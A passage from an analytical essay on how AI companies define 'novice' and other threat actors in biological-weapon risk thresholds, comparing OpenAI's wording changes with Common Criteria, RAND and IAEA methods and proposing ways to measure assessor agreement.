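A literature student who once took a biology course fits the 2023 example, but she hardly has a technical background. The technician may never have taken such a course, but fits the 2025 wording better. If the new phrase does require more than one course, it makes the threshold easier to cross, because a model can reach High by helping people who need less help. Raising the minimum skill of a "novice" therefore makes a policy more cautious.

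OpenAI changed the surrounding levels at the same time, and those changes mostly made the policy less strict.

| What the model enables | 2023 draft | Since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts are better able to make a known threat | Medium | No level |
| People with basic training can make a known threat | High | High |
| Anyone at all can make a known threat | Critical | High |
| An expert can develop a novel threat | High | No level, unless it is highly dangerous |
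| An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat | Critical | Critical |

In 2023, OpenAI's most serious category included models that let people with no training make a known weapon. Such a model would now be in a lower category, High, along with models that help only science graduates. This could matter because people with no training are by far the largest group, although Righetti's risk model assumes they are also much less likely to attempt an attack. OpenAI's use of "novice" makes the change easy to miss, since most people would take the word to include complete beginners.

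### The o1-preview decision

In September 2024, while the 2023 draft was in force, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI rated the model Medium for biological and other mass-casualty weapons because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It didn't rate the model High, reasoning that non-experts would need "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

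OpenAI's definition of the High level didn't mention hands-on skill. Its example was a biology course, and many people who have taken one have done little laboratory work, so it was reasonable to assume that the typical person in this tier lacked that skill. But the technician has ten years of hands-on experience. If the technician also has the equivalent of basic training, OpenAI's reason for ruling out High doesn't apply, because the model wouldn't have to replace a skill the technician already has. The technician probably lacks the planning, which o1-preview could help with.

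OpenAI could release the model without further safeguards because it was rated Medium. A High rating would have required OpenAI to reduce the risk before release.

Luca Righetti, whose risk model appeared earlier, argued in 2024 that OpenAI's tests didn't clearly support its conclusion. OpenAI was preparing a test in a real laboratory but released o1-preview before it had results to report, relying instead on three written tests. He reasoned that a written test can rule out danger only if it is easier than coaching a beginner and the model clearly fails it. On one test, o1-preview did at least as well as human experts. On another it scored well, but OpenAI gave no human score for comparison. On the third it did worse than the experts, who had software tools that the model did not.

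This criticism of the evidence doesn't establish that o1-preview was dangerous. A model can pass a written test and still be poor at guiding laboratory work. The laboratory trial that Righetti later helped to run found that even the models of mid-2025 made no clear difference to how many beginners completed its central exercises. So OpenAI was probably right about the average beginner in 2024, even though its tests couldn't show it. The trial excluded people with laboratory experience, so it can't show whether OpenAI was also right about the technician.

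OpenAI has since become more cautious. In February 2025 it kept its deep research tool at Medium, but warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In July it treated ChatGPT agent as High, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices this help. Its newest models have the same rating.

By 2025, OpenAI had changed the wording of the threshold, but the change in how it handled uncertainty mattered more. In 2024, it kept a model at Medium when it was unsure whether the model could make up for missing laboratory skill, whereas in 2025 being unsure about much the same question was enough for a High rating. Two companies with identical definitions of a novice could therefore rate the same model differently if they handled uncertainty differently.

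### When the label stays the same

A threshold can also move without any change of wording if the label is loose enough to cover different mixtures of people. Suppose a company strengthens its safeguards when an AI model doubles the success rate among people with undergraduate science degrees. Some of these graduates have laboratory practice and some don't. Suppose also that the model helps the two groups very differently.

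| | Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates without laboratory practice | 2% | 2.4% | 1.2 |
| Graduates with laboratory practice | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| Group with 90% unpractised and 10% practised | 3.8% | 7.16% | 1.88 |
| Group with half of each | 11% | 26.2% | 2.38 |

For the 90/10 group, the success rate without the model is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. With the model it is 0.9 × 2.4% + 0.1 × 50%, or 7.16%, which is 1.88 times as high. The same calculation gives 2.38 for the evenly mixed group. Only the evenly mixed group crosses the trigger, although the model is the same and everyone in both groups has the degree the label requires.

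The 90/10 group gets as close to doubling as it does because the practised tenth accounts for more than half of its successes even without the model. A few skilled people can therefore largely determine the result for a group of mostly beginners.

The company would have to add safeguards once about 14 in every 100 participants were practised. With 10, it would do nothing. Recruiters could easily add four practised people without intending to, for example by advertising in a biology department instead of across a whole university. Even if they drew 100 people at random from a population in which 10% had laboratory practice, they would get 14 or more practised people by chance about one time in eight.

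A different kind of trigger would move the tipping point but not eliminate it. Suppose the company required a gain of 10 percentage points instead of a doubling. The 90/10 group would gain 3.4 points and the evenly mixed group 15.2, and the model would cross the threshold once about a third of the participants had practice.

More precise wording would have a larger effect than either. If the company added "without laboratory practice" to its label, the ratio would be 1.2, far below the trigger, and if it added "with laboratory practice", the ratio would be 2.5, well above it. The same problem affects Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, which fell just short of a real trigger of this kind and used contractors whose backgrounds were not stated.

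## How could actors be described so that two assessors agree?

Two careful assessors can disagree about a "novice" because the label doesn't specify the person's skill, money or time, so each assessor has to choose them. Specialists in computer and nuclear security have the same problem when they describe attackers, and they mainly address it by listing such factors separately.

### Rating the attack instead of the attacker

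Common Criteria is an international scheme for testing the security of IT products such as smartcards. Its manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), includes a method for rating how demanding an attack is, in which evaluators award points for five factors. The manual is also an international standard, ISO/IEC 18045, which has the same content according to the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *CC Errata and Interpretation* (2024).

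| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, up to a week 1, up to a fortnight 2, up to a month 4; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited or unnecessary 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10, none: the attack is impossible |
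| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 |

The sum gives a rating of Basic (0–9), Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) or Beyond High (25 or more). The expertise levels depend on what people know about the type of product and how to attack it, with no reference to academic degrees. An "easy" window means the attacker needs less than a day with the product, "moderate" less than a month, and "difficult" a month or more.

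Suppose an office keeps its biscuits in a tin with an electronic lock, and three colleagues each find a way to open it.

| | Patient beginner | Handy colleague | Lock expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Eleven weeks: 10 | Three weeks: 4 | One afternoon: 0 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Proficient: 3 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public manual: 0 | Public manual: 0 | Public manual: 0 |
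| Window of opportunity | Difficult: 10 | Moderate: 4 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Rating | High | Enhanced-Basic | Enhanced-Basic |

The beginner is the least skilled of the three, but the beginner's attack gets the highest rating because it takes so long. The points measure what an attack requires, not how capable the attacker is. A product fails if even one attack rated below the level it is supposed to resist succeeds, so the tin's security depends on the two attacks that score 11.

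Those two attacks have the same score because the expert makes up for having little time with skill and equipment. Common Criteria allows factors to replace one another "in varying degrees". The only exception in the table is a window of "none", which rules out an attack whatever its other scores. A biological version would probably need more such exceptions, because someone who cannot get the necessary materials will fail however skilled they are.

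The points are also partly a matter of judgement. Common Criteria says its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) adjusts them for smartcards by scoring finding an attack and repeating it separately, then adding the two scores. According to a comparison by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, a very slow attack gets at most 19 points for time under the general method and at most 16 under the smartcard method (6 for finding it and 10 for repeating it). Biology would need its own values, and nobody has enough cases to set them with confidence.

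Scoring the two stages separately would suit AI thresholds, which already distinguish novel threats from known ones. But Common Criteria assumes that the first stage produces step-by-step instructions for repeating the attack on another copy of the product. Instructions may not be enough to repeat weapons work, since the Soviet weapons factory in Kazakhstan had extensive instructions and still needed five years.

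Even a detailed table doesn't guarantee agreement. In the manual's worked example, a layman guesses a four-digit pass number. There are 5,026 permitted numbers and the attacker can try 60 an hour, so success takes about 42 hours on average. The manual assumes "easy" access and gives a total of 1. But its own table gives one point for 42 hours and another for easy access, which makes 2. If the attacker needs access for all 42 hours, the window is "moderate" and the total is 5. All three totals are in the Basic band, so the broad bands keep this disagreement from changing the rating. However, the manual concludes that the attack falls below Basic, even though that band starts at zero.

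An AI developer could use a table like this to express uplift without deciding who is a novice. Suppose a chatbot explains the lock's manual so well that a beginner can do in three weeks what only the handy colleague could do before. The attack's score falls from 11 to 8, and its rating from Enhanced-Basic to Basic. An evaluator of IT products can check such a score by carrying out the attack. Nobody should carry out a biological attack to check its score, so scores for biological weapons would remain estimates.

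### Budgets, staff and deadlines

In 2024, RAND defined five levels of "operational capacity" for groups that might steal an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People | Skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
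| 1. Amateur attempts | 1 | Limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
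| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | Experienced in various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state support |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 | Years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

Each of RAND's levels covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" its description, so a hacker with $100,000 who is too capable for level 2 belongs in level 3. RAND treats the level titles only as examples, and the full definition overrides them. If a company treated "novice" the same way, readers could not rely on the word's everyday meaning.

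The levels still form a single scale, which cannot rank people with uneven abilities. RAND acknowledges that it has simplified several factors. The third level is the clearest example. It combines crime syndicates with employees who have far less money and expertise but much better access, because defending against either costs about the same. That grouping makes sense for someone buying defences, but it wouldn't help an assessor predict what either attacker could do.

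The funded team doesn't match a single level either. Its million-dollar budget matches level 3, its one-year timeframe matches level 4, its five members fall between levels 2 and 3, and none of them is an experienced professional. An assessor would have to decide which level the team is "comparable" to overall, but with the numbers, two assessors could at least see where they disagreed.

Biologists could use the same format but would need different figures. A thousand dollars and a few days may be enough for a simple cyberattack, but laboratory work needs premises and materials and can take weeks. Biologists would also have to specify whether the budget includes equipment the actor can already use. According to the FBI's account of the anthrax letters, Bruce Ivins needed little of his own money because he had his employer's laboratory.

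RAND also defined success for its experts and asked them to estimate the chance that one operation at a given level could succeed today against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Their estimates varied less for the three lower levels than for the two higher ones, and less for digital attacks than for spying, break-ins and supply-chain attacks. Assessors of biological threats may therefore find it hard to agree about well-resourced groups even with precise definitions, because the work is physical and there are few public cases.

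In the 2026 study, experts answered yes or no on whether each type of attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A middle score therefore means that the experts were split, not that they all thought the attack was moderately feasible. An AI company that reports only an average or median from its experts can hide the same kind of split, as Anthropic's three chemists showed.

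### The attacker a nuclear site must withstand

Nuclear regulators use a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a site's security must withstand. The IAEA, an international agency that advises governments on nuclear security, recommends starting with a national assessment that considers 20 kinds of information about each adversary. These include persistence, willingness to die, planning skill, practical experience, sources of funding and local supporters. AI companies' tiers of threat actors omit most of the 20.

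Officials then group the adversaries into types. They define each type by its attributes, as in RAND's levels, though they may label it "terrorists" or "criminals". The attributes must be a realistic combination, so officials shouldn't simply give one imaginary attacker the largest group, the best training and the most money. In biology, this rule would stop an assessor from giving one person the modeller's doctorate, the technician's bench skill and the funded team's money without some reason to expect such a person.

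Officials adjust for caution and cost only after they have described the adversaries. AI companies could easily do the same, and record the description and the adjustment separately so that readers can see why an assumption changed. When Anthropic changed its assumption about money from "funding" to "modest resources", readers couldn't tell whether the company had learned something about attackers or had chosen a less cautious assumption.

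Other parts of the nuclear approach would be harder to copy. A government authority writes the design basis threat and the site's operator has to meet it, whereas AI companies mostly write their own thresholds and judge their own models against them. The state also takes the main responsibility for attackers too strong for the operator, and it can send armed forces to a nuclear site because the site has a fence and a known location. It has no equivalent place to send them when an AI model gives advice to people in many countries at once.

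The IAEA suggests reviewing these threat descriptions every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something important changes. That would be slow for AI, since Anthropic used three wordings of one threshold within fourteen months. But an AI company could review its description of attackers on a schedule and its models much more often.

Governments keep finished design basis threats confidential because they could help an attacker find a site's limits. The public version is a template in which officials enter the level of funding as "low or high". This is no more precise than Meta's "well-resourced", and outsiders can't tell whether the confidential versions are better.

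### Four options for AI thresholds

The most direct solution is a full profile that gives a value for every factor affecting the actor's chance of success. Two assessors would then at least picture the same person. The company would have to research the values and keep them up to date.

A profile can look more certain than it is, because a budget of $50,000 sounds like a finding even if someone chose it as a round number. The company can reduce this problem by explaining where each value came from and testing whether a higher or lower one would change the verdict. If the verdict is the same at $20,000 and $100,000, the exact figure hardly matters.

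Companies can also exploit precise limits. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% for someone with $50,000, and from 5% to 30% for someone with $80,000. A company whose profile stops at $50,000 could report a gain of one percentage point and leave out the gain of 25 points just beyond the limit. Wording like RAND's "roughly comparable" makes this harder, but brings back some of the vagueness. It would be better to require assessors to test values just beyond each limit and report any large difference.

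Attackers might also learn from a detailed profile which resources are enough. The company could publish the actor's skill, budget and deadline but show the equipment and the assumed route only to outside reviewers. The public would then have to trust those reviewers.

A company could define skill by performance on harmless laboratory tasks instead of by education or years of practice. It might define an unpractised person as someone who can complete a simple exercise from written instructions but not a harder one. This would put the modeller and the technician in different groups based on what each can do in a laboratory. It would also not exclude people for having learned outside a university.

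Such tests are expensive, and people improve as they take them. The tests can also misclassify people. If a person counts as practised after succeeding in at least two of three attempts, someone with an 80% chance on each attempt would still fail the test about 10% of the time, and someone with a 20% chance would pass about 10% of the time. Someone with a 50% chance would be equally likely to pass or fail. A participant who wanted a place in a paid trial for beginners could also fail on purpose. The most serious objection is that a harmless task may need different skills from the dangerous one it represents, and assessors can't check this by testing the dangerous task.

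The company could also use several reference actors and strengthen its safeguards if the model significantly helped any of them. The modeller, the technician and the funded team could all be on the list without being ranked. This deals best with uneven abilities, but each actor needs a separate assessment, and more assessments produce more false alarms. If each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly finding significant help, and the errors are independent, three assessments have about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

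A company could choose reference actors whom its model happens not to help. One possible remedy comes from the IAEA's approach, which requires officials to document why they left out each adversary and to reconsider if new evidence appears. An AI company could publish a similar record of the actors it considered and rejected.

Triggers would depend less on describing a complete attacker if they were tied to bottlenecks, the stages at which many attempts fail, such as planning or practical work. The Frontier Model Forum already recommends testing whether a model helps with particular bottlenecks, as evidence for a larger decision. A company could go further and commit to stronger safeguards once a model helps enough with one of them. For example, the trigger might be people finishing a harmless task in half the usual time with the model, or needing half as many corrections from an expert.

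A bottleneck trigger would correct an imbalance in thresholds that concern a complete weapon. To show that a model has crossed such a threshold, an assessor needs evidence about every stage, and nobody can ethically test the whole process. To conclude that it hasn't, the assessor can point to one stage where evidence is missing. With the trigger, partial evidence would be enough for action. Anthropic extended its safeguards for Mythos 5 while judging that the model was below the threshold for novel weapons. A trigger agreed in advance would have made this voluntary step mandatory.

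The disadvantage is that removing one bottleneck helps some people far more than others. Suppose a model raises the chance of planning correctly from 50% to 90%. For someone with a 2% chance of completing the practical work, the overall chance rises from 1% to 1.8%. For someone with a 60% chance, it rises from 30% to 54%. The trigger would treat the two cases alike, although the gain in percentage points is 30 times as large in the second. So bottleneck triggers work best as early warnings, and the company still needs to describe the actor to estimate the danger. A public list of bottlenecks could also show attackers where to focus, so the company should describe the bottlenecks only in general terms.

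Using several reference actors with full profiles would probably improve agreement between assessors the most, provided that the profiles define hands-on skill through harmless tasks. Assessors could use bottleneck triggers until there is good evidence about a complete project.

### One tier rewritten

As an illustration, the table below rewrites OpenAI's "novice" as a full profile. The values in the right-hand column are invented, and OpenAI has not endorsed them.

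| Factor | OpenAI's wording | Illustrative profile |
|---|---|---|
| Education | "Basic relevant technical background" | At least one year of university science or equivalent work, with no upper limit |
| Hands-on skill | Not stated | Up to 100 hours of laboratory practice, and can complete no more than one of three agreed harmless tasks unaided |
| Skill with AI | Not stated | Has used AI models weekly for a year |
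| Team size | Not stated | One or two people |
| Money | Not stated | Up to $50,000 |
| Equipment | Not stated | An ordinary teaching laboratory, which doesn't count towards the budget |
| Time | Not stated | 20 hours a week for a year |
| Persistence | Not stated | Continues after failures until the year ends |
| Use of the model | Not stated | Unlimited, without safeguards |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | Tools available in 2021 |
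| Willingness to attack | Not stated | Assumed here and estimated separately |

The modeller now clearly fits, because a doctorate no longer excludes anyone and the modeller has almost no laboratory practice. The technician has far too much practice to fit, and the funded team is too large and has too much money. OpenAI would therefore need at least two more profiles to cover all three. The technician's profile could keep every row except hands-on skill, which might become "at least five years of laboratory work, and can complete all three tasks unaided". Assessors could then see how much of any difference in uplift came from practice.

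The profile lists willingness separately because it differs in kind from ability. Common Criteria says that "motivation" can mean how likely an attack is, how much the attacker values the target, or how much skill and money the attacker is prepared to use. It adds that the probability of attack is hard to derive from motivation except in extreme cases. The profile covers the attacker's readiness to use skill and money under money, time and persistence, while the likelihood of an attack belongs in the threat model.

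The profile describes only the person and the conditions, so OpenAI would still have to explain how much assistance is "meaningful".

### Measuring agreement

A company could test the new wording before adopting it by writing short descriptions of 100 invented people, including many difficult cases. Two assessors would independently decide which of them are novices using the old wording, and two other assessors would do the same using the new wording.

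The percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose each assessor calls 80 of the 100 people novices, and they give the same answer for 80 people in total. If they had given out their labels at random, they would still have matched about 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

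κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, which is poor for a decision this important. If the new wording raised the number of matching answers to 96 while each assessor still called 80 people novices, kappa would be about 0.88.

The company should then give assessors the same test results for a model and ask whether the model crosses the threshold. If they agree on how to classify the people but not on whether the model crosses the threshold, the problem is in another part of the threshold's wording, such as "meaningful". Using several pairs of assessors, some from outside the company, would show whether the agreement depends on habits that colleagues share.

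Assessors can also agree and be wrong. Two assessors who judge skill by academic degrees would wrongly agree that the technician is less capable than the modeller at laboratory work. To detect such errors, the company could ask assessors to predict how many people who fit each profile would complete a harmless laboratory task, then test the predictions in a trial.
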